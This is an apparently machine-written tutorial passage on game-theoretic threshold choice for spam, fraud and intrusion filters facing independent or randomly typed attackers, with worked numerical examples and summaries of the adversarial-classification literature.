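# Several attackers against one classifier: how independent and coordinated adversaries determine the defender's threshold

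## One attacker and one threshold

Adversarial classification is the study of filters that people try to get past by changing their behaviour. The usual examples are spam filters, card-fraud detectors and intrusion detectors. Most of them use a classifier, a program that sorts items into harmless and harmful, to give each email, payment or network connection a score for how suspicious it looks. The defender, whoever runs the filter, picks a threshold, and the filter flags every item that scores at or above it.

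An online shop's payment filter can face several unrelated attackers. One tests stolen card numbers with tiny purchases to find out which cards still work. Another has a single working stolen card and wants to buy an expensive phone before the owner notices. A third uses his own card and plans to tell his bank later that he never bought anything. They are after different sums, and some are much better than others at making a payment look ordinary, but the shop applies one threshold to all of them and to its honest customers. This section starts with a single attacker because the choice of threshold is easiest to see in that case, and the calculation for several attackers uses the same pieces.

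### Scores, false alarms and disguises

Apache SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores* describes one of the simplest filters of this kind. SpamAssassin, an open-source mail filter, checks each message against a list of rules, adds the scores of the rules that apply, and marks the message as spam if the total reaches a threshold. The default threshold is 5.0, which the documentation describes as quite aggressive and suitable for a single user. An older manual hosted by MetaCPAN, an archive of Perl software, advises internet providers to use 8.0 or 10.0 instead, and to delete mail automatically only at 15.0 or higher, since users will otherwise complain about false alarms, which are honest items that the filter flags. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but lets more spam through.

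Payment companies offer the same trade-off. Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls* describes scores from 0 to 99 and settings that move the blocking thresholds toward fraud protection or toward revenue.

If harmful items never changed, the defender could count the missed attacks and false alarms at each possible threshold and choose the one that does the least harm. But attackers interfere in two ways, which NIST (2025), the US standards agency, separates by timing. Evasion happens once the classifier is in use, when the attacker alters an item so that the classifier mislabels it. Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker inserts or modifies some of the examples from which the classifier learns. Researchers demonstrated poisoning against spam filters as early as 2008. *A survey of game theoretic approach for adversarial machine learning* (Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi) notes that poisoning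 is usually the harder attack because it often requires the ability to tamper with the training data and their labels.

Evasion affects the threshold most directly. For example, a spammer pads a message with harmless words, or a card thief keeps each charge small. Any such change that lowers an item's score is a perturbation, and the attack budget is the largest total reduction an attacker can achieve.

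### Who moves first

The defender's best threshold depends on what the attacker does, and the attacker's best disguise depends on the threshold. In game theory, a best response is a player's best choice given what the others do. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's choice is a best response to the others' choices, so no player can gain by changing only its own. In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits first, and the other, the follower, observes that commitment and responds. The leader therefore has to work out how the follower would respond to each possible choice before committing to one.

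A running filter looks more like the Stackelberg case, because it stays in place for weeks or months and anyone can send it test items. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, objected to earlier work that gave the attacker perfect knowledge of the classifier, and studied how much an attacker could learn by probing. According to Dasgupta and Collins (2019), in *A Survey of Game Theoretic Approaches for Adversarial Machine Learning in Cybersecurity*, Lowd and Meek's method found disguises within 17% of the lowest possible cost after a few thousand queries to a spam filter. The threshold alone is far easier to find than the whole scoring rule. An attacker who could give test items any score they chose would find a whole-number threshold on a 0-to-99 scale in about seven tries, by halving the range each time. Real attackers seldom have that much control, so full knowledge is a pessimistic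 assumption, though a reasonable one to plan around.

### Attacker A

In an invented example, honest scores follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The defender loses 100 if it flags all honest traffic and proportionally less if it flags only some, so flagging 5% means a loss of 5. An item passes only if its score is strictly below the threshold $t$.

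Attacker A's items start at a score of 4. Only about 3 in 100,000 honest items score that high, so A is very easy to catch without a disguise. A has a budget of 2, which means it can lower the score by up to 2 without penalty. If A gets through, A gains 10 and the defender loses 10.

The lowest score A can reach is $4 - 2 = 2$. At a threshold of exactly 2, an item with a score of 2 does not pass, so the filter still stops A. At any higher threshold A can slip underneath. The cut-off of an attacker is the highest threshold that still blocks that attacker, and A's cut-off is therefore 2. Writing $\Phi(t)$ for the share of honest items that score below $t$, the defender's loss is

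$$L(t) = 100\,(1 - \Phi(t)) + \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } t \le 2 \\ 10 & \text{if } t > 2. \end{cases}$$

| Threshold | Cost of false alarms | Loss to attacker A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 15.87 | 0 | 15.87 |
| 1.5 | 6.68 | 0 | 6.68 |
| 2.0 | 2.28 | 0 | 2.28 |
| 2.1 | 1.79 | 10 | 11.79 |
| 3.0 | 0.13 | 10 | 10.13 |
| 4.0 | 0.003 | 10 | 10.003 |
| No filter | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Below 2, raising the threshold only removes false alarms, so the loss falls. Just above 2 the loss jumps by 10, then falls towards 10 as the threshold rises further, but never below it. The best threshold is therefore $t = 2$, where the loss is 2.28, compared with 10 with no filter. This loss comes entirely from false alarms. A gets nothing, but because A can reach a score of 2, the defender has to flag honest items that score 2 or more.

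Because of the jump, setting the threshold slightly too high is also much worse than setting it slightly too low. The defender loses 2.28 at the best threshold, 2.87 at 1.9 and 11.79 at 2.1. A defender who is unsure of A's exact budget is therefore safer with a lower threshold.

Blocking is not always worth the trouble. Against a single attacker with cut-off $c$ who would cost the defender $v$, the smallest achievable loss is

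$$\min\{\,v,\; 100\,(1 - \Phi(c))\,\}.$$

The defender either accepts the false alarms at the cut-off or lets the attacker through. With a budget of 3, A would have a cut-off of 1, and blocking A would cause false-alarm losses of 15.87 to prevent a loss of 10. The two losses are equal at a cut-off of about 1.28, which corresponds to a budget of about 2.72. If the attacker's budget is larger than that, the defender does better to stop filtering, at least when A is the only attacker.

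The order of moves doesn't matter in this example. If A pushes every item down to 2, the defender's best response is a threshold of 2, and A can't do better against that threshold by choosing another score. So the Stackelberg solution is also a Nash equilibrium. This depends on the disguise itself not reducing A's payoff, as the end of the section will show.

### The trouble with past attacks

Suppose the defender has a year of records from before A began to disguise anything, and all of A's items score 4. Based on these records, the defender would set the threshold at 4, which would have caught every item while losing only 0.003 to false alarms. Once that threshold is in force, A lowers each score slightly and gets every item past the filter. The defender then loses 10.003, slightly more than with no filter. Lowering the threshold as a safety margin does not help unless the margin covers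 A's whole budget. At a threshold of 3, for example, the defender loses 10.13.

The error is easy to make with ordinary tools. When a shop changes its risk setting, Stripe shows it an estimate of the fraud that the new setting will block, projected from the last four months of payments. The projection is reasonable for honest customers, who will probably shop as before, but for fraudsters it describes only what they did under the old setting.

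*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) was the first paper to treat the whole problem systematically as a game between a classifier and an adversary. It starts with naive Bayes, a standard spam filter that adds up the evidence from each word that a message is spam. The adversary looks for the set of changes that brings the total under the threshold with the smallest loss to itself, and makes them only if that loss is less than the gain from getting the message through. To anticipate this, the improved filter identifies, for every message that looks innocent, which spam messages the adversary would have turned into exactly this one, and adds their probabilities to the evidence that the message is spam.

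The experiment compared a standard spam filter with an adversary-aware one on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages, counting a false alarm as ten times as bad as a missed spam. Before the adversary adapted, the standard filter missed 94 of the 481 spam messages. When the adversary could add up to 20 words to each message, it missed all 481. The adversary-aware filter missed 93 of the same disguised messages and flagged no legitimate mail. In a harder test, the adversary could replace words with synonyms, and the standard filter missed 408 spam messages while the adversary-aware one missed 164.

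The 93 is close to a best case, because the aware filter faced the attack its designers had built it to expect, and both sides knew every cost. When Dalvi and colleagues let the two sides keep adapting to each other in the word-adding test, their strategies never stabilized. Words that the adversary used as camouflage soon appeared in so much spam that they stopped looking innocent. The adversary then dropped them, they began to look innocent again, and the cycle restarted.

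In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, Brückner and Scheffer (2011) later modelled a defender who commits to a filter first and expects the attacker to respond. They also explained that planning for a Nash equilibrium is unsafe if the attacker does not play the equilibrium, if the two sides aim for different equilibria, or if the attacker can probe the filter before choosing. Their Stackelberg filter avoids these problems, but they still assume that the attacker minimises a cost function the defender can write down.

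They trained several filters on old mail from four collections and tested them on later mail in chronological order. Their best Stackelberg version did significantly better than a support vector machine, a standard classifier that ignores the adversary, in 69 comparisons and significantly worse in 6. Against a filter built on the simultaneous, Nash version of the game, the counts were 16 and 14. Anticipating an adversary helped a good deal on these data, but the order of moves hardly mattered. The test was limited because the mail came from archives. Its senders were reacting to the filters of their time and could not respond to the ones under test.

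### Why attackers settle just below a fixed threshold

For attacker A, lowering a score is free. Often it isn't. A thief who keeps each charge small enough to look normal steals less per charge, and a network intruder who scans slowly finds fewer weak machines. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, studied this situation, with both sides moving simultaneously. Their attacker picks one pattern of behaviour $v$ from a finite list and receives

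$$R(v) - c_d \cdot [\text{the defender flags } v],$$

where $R(v)$ is the reward and $c_d$ is a fixed penalty for getting caught. The defender loses what the attacker gains and also pays for false alarms.

The defender could flag any combination of patterns, and 20 patterns allow over a million combinations. Dritsoula and colleagues proved that the defender loses nothing by considering only thresholds on the attacker's reward, of which there are 21. In their proof, both sides' payoffs depend on the defender's strategy only through the probability of flagging each pattern. In equilibrium, the defender must flag a more rewarding pattern with at least as high a probability as a less rewarding one, since otherwise the attacker would switch to the more rewarding one. The defender can produce any such probabilities by choosing at random among thresholds. The filter should therefore rank items by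 how much an attacker would gain from them, which may differ from how odd they look.

The defender should usually choose at random, too, as an invented example with three patterns shows. The attacker can take 1, 2 or 3 units and loses 4 if the defender flags the attack. 70% of honest users behave like the 1-unit attack, 20% like the 2-unit attack and 10% like the 3-unit attack. The defender would lose 8 by flagging every honest user.

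Suppose the defender flags only the 3-unit pattern. The attacker then takes 2, the best reward below the threshold. The defender's best response is to lower the threshold to 2, and the attacker drops to 1. To catch that, the defender would have to flag everybody and lose 8 to gain 4, so it does better to flag nobody. The attacker then takes 3, and the defender goes back to flagging only the 3-unit pattern. No fixed threshold is stable, because an attacker who knows the threshold knows exactly how much is safe to take.

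The solution is for the defender to randomise, flagging nobody half the time, using a threshold of 3 a quarter of the time and a threshold of 2 the remaining quarter. Attacks of 1, 2 and 3 units then carry detection risks of 0, 1/4 and 1/2, and each earns the attacker 1 on average. The defender's probabilities follow the general formula of Dritsoula and colleagues, which gives each threshold inside the range in use a probability equal to the extra reward at that step divided by $c_d$. The attacker also randomises, taking 1 unit 40% of the time, 2 units 40% of the time and 3 units 20% of the time. The 2-unit and 3-unit attacks occur in the same ratio as the honest behaviour they resemble. Whatever the attacker does, the defender's mixture gives an expected result no worse than in equilibrium.

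It is doubtful how far this carries over to an ordinary filter, because the attacker in the model keeps the reward even after detection. That assumption fits a malicious app that earns money until the store removes it, but Dritsoula and colleagues exclude the standard spam case, in which a blocked message earns nothing. Attacker A gives up no reward by using the whole budget, so A never begins the retreat that makes a fixed threshold unstable in the three-pattern case, and $t = 2$ holds.

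All of this work also models a single opponent. Brückner and Scheffer merged all email senders, honest or not, into one player and did not model competition among them. Dritsoula and colleagues noted that two or more types of strategic attacker would change their game significantly and break the matrix form their analysis depends on. In the running example, adding a second attacker, B, with a different cut-off creates a difficulty because the defender then has to decide whose cut-off is worth meeting.

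## Independent attackers facing a fixed threshold

Attacker B starts at a score of 4, as A does, but has a budget of 3 and causes the defender a loss of 15 if it gets through. B can lower its score to 1, so its cut-off is 1, while A's is 2. The two attackers are independent, meaning each maximises its own payoff without agreements or shared resources. In the simplest case there are also no externalities between them, so neither attacker's actions affect the other's payoff. As before, the defender commits to a threshold first, and each attacker then gets its score under it if its budget allows.

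Each attacker's best response then depends only on the threshold. Zhou and colleagues use this kind of independence to reduce a game with attackers of $m$ types to $m$ games with a single attacker each. This reduction works for predicting what the attackers will do, but the defender cannot pick a threshold for each attacker and combine the answers, because one threshold has to serve for all of them.

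### Adding up the loss

Let $F$ be the cost of flagging all honest traffic, $d_i$ the damage attacker $i$ does by getting through, and $c_i$ that attacker's cut-off. At threshold $t$ the defender loses

$$L(t) = F\,(1 - \Phi(t)) + \sum_{i:\; c_i < t} d_i .$$

The sum runs over the attackers who get through. In the running example $F$ is 100, but a real defender has to estimate it, and lost sales are only part of it. *FraudFox* (2026), which describes a fraud-detection system, counts the cost of a human investigation and the "friction" for an honest customer, such as a coupon or lost future business. *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016) similarly weighs investigation costs against attack damage, for a single attacker who knows the threshold.

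A published loss with more than one source of attack appears in the work of Laszka, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos (2015), in *Optimal Personalized Filtering Against Spear-Phishing Attacks*. Their mail filter faces one attacker who picks particular employees and a background of untargeted malicious mail. For an employee whom the attacker has picked, the organisation loses

$$f\,(L + N) + FP(f)\,C,$$

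where $f$ is the share of malicious mail that gets through, $L$ and $N$ are the possible damage from targeted and untargeted mail, $FP(f)$ is the resulting rate of false alarms, and $C$ is the cost of filtering out all of that employee's legitimate mail. The two kinds of damage add up, but the organisation pays for its false alarms only once. The same is true of $L(t)$, and it is the reason that two attackers can call for a different threshold from either of them alone.

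### Which thresholds are worth considering

As with A alone, raising the threshold as far as the next cut-off only removes false alarms, and above the highest cut-off the defender does better with no filter. With $n$ attackers, the defender therefore has to compare at most $n + 1$ options, namely the $n$ cut-offs and no filter.

Setting a price is a problem with the same structure. In *Dynamic Pricing with Finitely Many Unknown Valuations*, Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and Perchet (2018) consider buyers who fall into a limited number of types, each with a maximum price it will pay. The best price is always one of these maximums, because a seller charging an amount between two of them could raise the price slightly without losing a sale.

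For A and B the options are 1, 2 and no filter. The table adds two other thresholds for comparison.

| Threshold | Cost of false alarms | Loss to A | Loss to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 15.87 | 0 | 0 | 15.87 |
| 1.5 | 6.68 | 0 | 15 | 21.68 |
| 2.0 | 2.28 | 0 | 15 | 17.28 |
| 3.0 | 0.13 | 10 | 15 | 25.13 |
| No filter | 0 | 10 | 15 | 25 |

The best threshold is 1, but it would be 2 against A alone. The defender would not filter against B alone, because blocking B causes false alarms worth 15.87 and prevents damage of only 15.

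B becomes worth blocking because the defender already accepts some false alarms to stop A. At a threshold of 2, the loss from false alarms is 2.28. Lowering the threshold to 1 to stop B as well raises it to 15.87. This increase of 13.59 is less than the 15 the defender would lose by letting B through. A defender who considered each attacker separately would compare the full 15.87 with 15, so they would block A, let B through and lose 17.28 in total.

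The best threshold against both attackers together is stricter than the best threshold against either alone. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) studies a similar problem in which this cannot happen. Two groups of candidates try to raise their scores to gain admission, and one group can do so more easily. The paper proves that the institution's best single threshold for everybody always lies between the two that would suit each group alone. It wrongly admits some unqualified candidates from the group with the advantage and wrongly rejects some qualified candidates from the other. Each group in that model brings its own qualified candidates, so the institution's errors on the two groups add up. A and B instead hide among the same honest customers, so errors on those customers count only once. If each attacker came with a separate honest population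 of the same size, the best threshold would be 2, with a loss of 19.55, compared with 31.73 at a threshold of 1.

The formula implies that adding an independent attacker never raises the best threshold. An attacker with cut-off $c$ adds the same damage at every threshold above $c$ and none at or below it. The best threshold therefore either stays where it was or moves to a value at or below $c$, so a new attacker can make it worthwhile to switch a filter on but never to switch it off.

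The rule depends on damages adding up, which they do not do in every model. *Adversarial Clustering* (Wei, Xi and Kantarcioglu, 2018) simulates a defender who accepts only items inside a boundary around normal data, while attackers who do not cooperate move their items towards the centre. When the defender moved first, the best oval boundary had a size of 0.29 against one attacker and 0.71 against three under the mildest penalty for disguise, so the larger group faced a looser boundary. Under the harshest penalty, the size fell from 0.83 to 0.20. But the defender's loss in these simulations depends on the rate at which harmful items get in, which cannot exceed 1 however many attackers there are. The attackers also lose value the further they move, and the extra ones start from different places, so the simulations do not isolate the effect of the number of attackers.

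### The average attacker

A defender facing two attackers with budgets of 2 and 3 might model them as one attacker with the average budget, 2.5, and their total damage, 25. This attacker's cut-off is 1.5. Blocking it would cause a false-alarm loss of 6.68 and appear to prevent the damage of 25, so the defender sets the threshold at 1.5 and expects to lose 6.68.

The actual loss is 21.68, because B has a budget of 3 and passes. The threshold is too high to stop B and lower than it needs to be to stop A. A threshold of 2 would also have blocked only A, and would have reduced the loss from false alarms by 4.41. Giving B more weight because it does more damage increases the total loss. The weighted average budget is 2.6, which puts the threshold at 1.4 and the loss at 23.08. Any average of two different budgets gives a threshold strictly between those needed to stop each attacker, and no threshold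 in that range can be optimal.

Experiments with image classifiers show a milder version of the problem. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained copies of the same neural network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, each against attacks of a fixed strength. They measure strength as the largest change to a pixel, on a scale of 255. The copy trained against attacks of strength 4 classified 65.51% of images correctly at that strength but only 36.57% at strength 8. The copy trained against strength 8 reached 43.10% there and did no worse at 4, with 65.71%. But it was less accurate on unaltered images, at 84.07%, compared with 88.51% for the copy trained against strength 4 and 95.09% for ordinary training.

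These networks get worse gradually as attacks become stronger than those they were trained on, whereas B gets past a threshold of 1.5 every time. In both cases, though, protection against the stronger attack also covers the weaker one and leads to more errors on unaltered inputs. Hou and Liu propose a single network that performs almost as well as the specialised copies at most attack strengths, but it needs the attack's strength as an input. A shop that cannot tell A's payments from B's cannot supply it.

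Planning for the most capable attacker instead of the average one happens to give the right answer here, but it would fail if B's damage were 10. The defender would then imagine one attacker with a budget of 3 and total damage of 20, set the threshold at 1 and lose 15.87, although a threshold of 2 would have reduced the loss to 12.28. In a related result from their earlier work, Zhou and colleagues report that classifiers trained to expect attackers who could change items almost without limit lost accuracy when the real attacks were mild.

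### Jumps in the best threshold

The next table keeps everything fixed except the damage B does.

| B's damage | Loss at $t = 1$ | Loss at $t = 2$ | Loss with no filter | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15.87 | 7.28 | 15 | 2 |
| 10 | 15.87 | 12.28 | 20 | 2 |
| 13 | 15.87 | 15.28 | 23 | 2 |
| 14 | 15.87 | 16.28 | 24 | 1 |
| 20 | 15.87 | 22.28 | 30 | 1 |

The threshold stays at 2 until B's damage reaches 13.59, then drops directly to 1, skipping 1.5 because no attacker's cut-off is there. This drop raises the share of honest customers whom the filter flags from 2.28% to 15.87%. Both thresholds give the defender the same total loss at the switch, so a small error in estimating B's damage near that point adds little to the defender's loss, but it can determine which of the two rates honest customers face.

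The best threshold depends on whether the damage an attacker does exceeds the extra false alarms needed to stop it, so the attacker with the largest budget doesn't always determine the threshold. When B's damage is 13, for example, B has a larger budget than A and does more harm, but the best threshold is still A's cut-off.

Changing A's damage produces a stranger jump. With B's damage back at 15 and A's at 0.5, the defender does best without a filter. If A's damage rises to 1, the best choice becomes a threshold of 1, which is the cut-off of B, the stronger attacker. The defender then loses 15.87, compared with 16 without a filter and 17.28 at A's cut-off of 2.

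Hu and colleagues found a similar abruptness in a special case of their admissions model, with evenly spread candidates, equally large groups and equally bad errors. If one group's costs are a fixed fraction of the other's, the best threshold is at one end of the possible range when the cost curves bend upwards and at the other when they bend downwards. When the costs are straight lines, every threshold in the range is equally good, but even a slight curve puts the best threshold at one end or the other.

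Because of these jumps, the defender should compare all the options rather than lower the threshold one attacker at a time. Suppose B's damage is 12 and a third attacker, C, has a cut-off of 0.9 and damage of 5. Lowering the threshold from 2 to 1 would add 13.59 in false alarms to save 12, so a defender who considers one attacker at a time would stop at 2 and lose 19.28. Lowering it from 2 to 0.9 would add 16.13 in false alarms but save 17, for a total loss of 18.41.

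### What the result depends on

The calculation assumes that the defender knows every cut-off, and knowing the cut-offs matters more than knowing the damages. Against the original A and B, choosing a threshold of 1 over 2 reduces the loss by only 1.41. If B's budget is slightly more than 3, B evades the threshold of 1 and the loss is 30.87, which is worse than having no filter.

Learning the cut-offs from experience is possible but slow, to judge by the pricing problem. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues compared a seller who has to discover the buyers' valuations with one who knows the possible valuations and only has to learn which is the best price. When that price is clearly better than the others, the informed seller's total shortfall can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the number of buyers. With three or more unknown valuations, no method can guarantee such slow growth, and the shortfall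 can grow roughly with the square root of that number of buyers.

Real attackers may not have sharp cut-offs. In *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) argue that if people knew a threshold exactly and responded perfectly, their scores would bunch on its favourable side. They point to American credit scores from 2003, which showed no break at 620, a common cut-off for loans on good terms. Scores on New York school exams did show breaks until reforms that began in 2012, because the teachers who marked the exams knew the pass mark and could nudge a score over it. Jagadeesan and colleagues propose a model in which each person aims at a slightly wrong threshold, and find that it leads to less extreme rules.

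A little imprecision in the attackers' disguises is enough to move the best threshold from B's end of the range to A's, even though neither attacker becomes weaker on average. Suppose A's and B's disguised items no longer land exactly on 2 and 1 but scatter around those scores with a standard deviation of 0.1. The defender now needs a threshold of about 0.87 to stop nearly all of B's items, which gives a total loss of about 20.7. A threshold of about 1.82 stops most of A's items but lets B's through, and the total loss is about 18.8.

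The calculation also depends on both attackers looking suspicious on the same score. If A's payments stood out only on one score and B's only on another, stopping A would not help stop B. The defender would then decide on each attacker separately and would let B through. Laszka and colleagues instead relax the single threshold by giving each employee their own. On two real-world datasets, this led to lower losses than thresholds that ignored how the attacker picks targets.

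Even with one score, a single threshold is not always the best rule. Penn and Patty (2025), in *Classification in Equilibrium*, proved that such a rule is best in a basic model where people decide whether to comply with a standard. Once people can also easily fake compliance, the best rule may reward only scores between two cut-points. Neither A nor B can score above 4, so the defender could safely add a second cut-point there and pass anything above it, but this would save only 0.003.

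Finally, the analysis assumes that B does damage of 15 whether or not the filter stops A. If both were emptying the same stolen accounts, blocking A might leave more for B. The best threshold would still be one of the cut-offs or no filter, but the defender could no longer measure each attacker's damage separately and add the figures. If A's activity changed how far B could lower its score, the cut-offs would change.

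## Attackers of unknown type and randomised thresholds

So far the defender has known exactly which attackers it faces, but a real shop usually knows less. It may know that some fraudsters want expensive phones while others only test card numbers, and roughly how common each kind is, but not which kind will send the next payment. Game theorists model this as a single opponent whose type is random. An attacker's type describes its goals and abilities, and the defender knows only how likely each type is. A game with such types is called a Bayesian game.

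### Replacing several attackers with one

The same model can also represent several independent attackers who are all present. De Nittis, Marchesi and Gatti (2018), in *Computing the Strategy to Commit to in Polymatrix Games (Extended Version)*, give the example of a guard who patrols an airport, a bank and a church while two gangs each choose one of the three to rob. Neither gang's payoff depends on what the other does. This game is equivalent to one in which the guard faces a single gang, which is either of the two with some probability, because any choice of strategies gives every player the same expected payoff in both games. Li, Conitzer and Korzhyk (2016), in *Catcher-Evader Games*, use the same equivalence. In their model, a type that appears half the time counts as an attacker who is always present with half the resources.

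A defender who omits this scaling can choose the wrong threshold. In the running example, attackers A and B are both present and do damage of 10 and 15 if they get through. A single attacker who is A or B with equal probability must do damage of 20 as A or 30 as B to pose the same threat. Without this doubling, the defender would expect to lose 9.78 at a threshold of 2 and 15.87 at a threshold of 1, and would choose 2, although the best threshold against A and B together is 1.

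Because only one type is ever present after the conversion, the model cannot represent externalities, such as one thief emptying an account before another gets to it, or damage that depends on attackers acting at the same time. Suppose two attackers are each active on half of all days, and do damage of 10 on a day when only one is active but 40 when both are. The average daily damage is 10 if they never overlap, 15 if they choose their days independently and 20 if they always choose the same days. If the damages add up, as they do for A and B, correlation makes no difference to the average loss. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (Personnat, Lin and colleagues, 2025) allows for correlation between the attackers' types by keeping the attackers separate. With $n$ attackers of $K$ possible types each, the defender may then need the probabilities of $K^n$ combinations.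 Even this model assumes that no attacker's action affects another's payoff.

### A loud attack and a quiet one

In an invented example, an intruder can choose between a loud attack and a quiet one. The defender chooses how often to flag activity of each kind, and honest activity that looks the same is flagged at the same rate. If the defender always flags the loud pattern, it loses 2 to false alarms for every attack it faces. If it always flags the quiet pattern, it loses 6, because more honest users behave that way. A detected attack gains nothing, and the defender loses whatever an undetected one gains. Type 1 gains 10 from an undetected loud attack and 4 from an undetected quiet one, while type 2 gains 5 and 8.

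Against type 1 alone, the defender should flag loud attacks with probability 0.6. A loud attack is then worth $10 \times 0.4 = 4$ on average to the attacker, the same as a quiet one, and the defender loses $4 + 0.6 \times 2 = 5.2$. To reduce the attacker's gain further, the defender would have to flag both patterns more often, and the extra flagging would add a loss of 1.7 for every 1 it took from the attacker. Against type 2 alone, by the same reasoning, the defender should flag quiet attacks with probability 0.375 and never flag loud ones, for a loss of 7.25.

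| Policy | Loss against type 1 | Loss against type 2 | Average if equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Flag loud attacks with probability 0.6 | 5.2 | 9.2 | 7.2 |
| Flag quiet attacks with probability 0.375 | 12.25 | 7.25 | 9.75 |
| Do both | 7.45 | 8.45 | 7.95 |
| Flag everything | 8 | 8 | 8 |

If the types are equally likely, the policy for type 1 is best, and type 2 can use its favourite attack without risk. Reducing type 2's gain by 1 adds 0.75 in false-alarm losses. This is worthwhile when every attacker is of type 2, but when only half are, the average benefit is just 0.5. Combining the two separate policies does worse than using the type 1 policy alone, and slightly better than flagging everything.

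### The general solution

Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, solve this problem for any finite number of types and patterns. They build on the single-attacker model of Dritsoula and colleagues, but drop its assumption that an attacker keeps the reward even after detection. In their model, an attacker of type $i$ whose attack looks like $v$ gains $g_i(v)$ if undetected and loses $h_i(v)$ if detected. The defender receives the opposite payoff, and also loses $C_{fa}(v)$ each time it flags an honest item that looks like $v$.

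As in the single-attacker model, only the probability $\pi(v)$ of flagging each pattern matters, so the defender can choose these probabilities directly. To hold type $i$ to an average gain of at most $G_i$, it has to flag each pattern often enough that no attack is worth more than $G_i$ to that type. The lowest probabilities that do this for all types at once are

$$\pi_G(v) = \max_i\, \max\left\{0,\; \frac{g_i(v) - G_i}{g_i(v) + h_i(v)}\right\}.$$

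With $m$ types, the defender now has only $m$ numbers to choose, however many patterns there are. Let $p_a$ be the share of all items that are attacks, $p_i$ the share of attacks that come from type $i$, and $P_0(v)$ the probability that an honest item looks like $v$. The defender picks $G_1, \ldots, G_m$ to minimise

$$p_a \sum_i p_i G_i + (1 - p_a) \sum_v C_{fa}(v)\, P_0(v)\, \pi_G(v).$$

In the loud and quiet example with equally likely types, the solution is $G_1 = 4$ and $G_2 = 8$. The formula gives the loud pattern a probability of $(10 - 4)/10 = 0.6$ and the quiet pattern a probability of 0.

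The proof reduces the game to a min-max problem, in which the defender looks for the policy with the smallest average loss against the most damaging responses. The attackers' choices cannot change the defender's loss from false alarms, so adding this loss to the attackers' payoffs does not change their behaviour. The attackers then gain exactly what the defender loses. In such a zero-sum game, the defender's equilibrium strategy is also its min-max strategy, and it is the same whether the defender commits first or both sides move at once.

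The result is still a threshold rule. The defender uses $\pi_G(v)$ as the item's score and draws a threshold uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The loud pattern has a score of 0.6, so the threshold falls at or below it 60% of the time. These scores come from the attackers' payoffs, unlike the suspicion scores of an ordinary spam filter, and the two may rank items differently.

Randomising would not help against A and B, who lose nothing by disguising themselves. The defender's expected loss would be an average of the losses at fixed thresholds, which cannot be lower than the smallest of them.

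### Training on past payments

A full description of honest traffic is out of reach when items have many features, so Roussillon and Loiseau replace it in the formula with a sample. Each honest item in the training data adds $C_{fa}(v)\,\pi_G(v)$ to the defender's loss, each past attack by type $i$ adds $G_i$, and a linear program finds the values of $G$ that minimise the total. The defender doesn't have to estimate $P_0$, $p_a$ or $p_i$ separately, but it does have to know what every type would gain or lose from each pattern in the sample. The method uses only the number of past attacks by each type, so it avoids fitting a threshold to how attacks looked before the attackers adapted.

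As the sample grows, the chance of missing the exact optimum shrinks exponentially, though the rate may be slow. The number of possible patterns does not affect how much computation the linear program takes.

For their main simulation, Roussillon and Loiseau used a public dataset of 284,807 payments that European cardholders made in September 2013, of which about 0.172% were fraudulent. The average payment was €88.35 and the largest was €25,691.16. Each record has 31 features, but the simulation uses only the amount $A$. The simulation replaces the recorded frauds with a single type of thief, who chooses an amount and gains all of it if the payment goes through and nothing if the bank blocks it. Blocking an honest payment costs the bank a fraction $\ell$ of the amount.

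With these payoffs, the bank never flags payments up to some amount $G$ and flags larger ones with probability $1 - G/A$. A thief then gains $G$ on average from any payment of $G$ or more. When false alarms cost 0.6% of the payment, the trained filter flags a €700 payment with a probability of about 0.9, so $G$ is roughly €70. When they cost 7.4%, the probability is about 0.1 and $G$ is roughly €630. Setting the derivative of the bank's loss to zero shows that the share of honest payments larger than $G$ must equal $p_a / ((1 - p_a)\,\ell)$, which is about 29% in the first case and 2.3% in the second.

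The simulation shows how the policy responds to the cost of false alarms, but it has only one attacker type, so it does not test uncertainty about types. The policy is also far from a usable filter. At the lower cost, the bank would flag about 30% of honest €100 payments, because the amount alone is such weak evidence of who is paying.

Roussillon and Loiseau included several types of attacker in artificial games. In one, attacks are numbered from 0 to 100, honest behaviour clusters around 20, and one item in five is an attack. Type 1 gains most from high numbers and type 2 from low ones. When the two types were equally likely, type 1 could use more rewarding attacks than when it was the only type. When type 2 made up only 5% of attackers, type 1 had to shift towards less rewarding attacks, while type 2 did better than before. Type 2 was also better off overall, because many honest users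 behave like its best attacks, so flagging those attacks causes more false alarms.

This is consistent with the earlier rule that an additional independent attacker never raises the best threshold, because that rule applies to attackers who bring additional attacks. In these games the total share of attacks is fixed, so a new type makes the existing ones rarer. If both types in the loud and quiet example were always present, each with its full gains, the defender would do best to flag everything and would lose 8. With the policy that was best for equally likely types, the defender would lose 13.2.

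Another artificial game had four types and 19 yes-or-no features, which allow 524,288 patterns. Training sets of only 100 items gave nearly optimal results, though never the exact optimum. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a filter that flagged nothing would also have come within a few percent of the optimum. Only one item in ten was an attack, and every undetected attack gained between 10 and 20. The artificial version of the card game is a better test. Its average result was close to optimal with a training set of 5,000 payments, when 25,692 amounts were possible.

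### Bayesian Stackelberg games

Roussillon and Loiseau's game is an unusually easy member of a larger family. A Bayesian Stackelberg game is a Stackelberg game in which the leader does not know the follower's type and may commit to a random strategy. If type $\theta$ has probability $\mu_\theta$ and responds to the leader's strategy $x$ with action $a_\theta(x)$, the leader maximises

$$\sum_\theta \mu_\theta\, u(x, a_\theta(x)).$$

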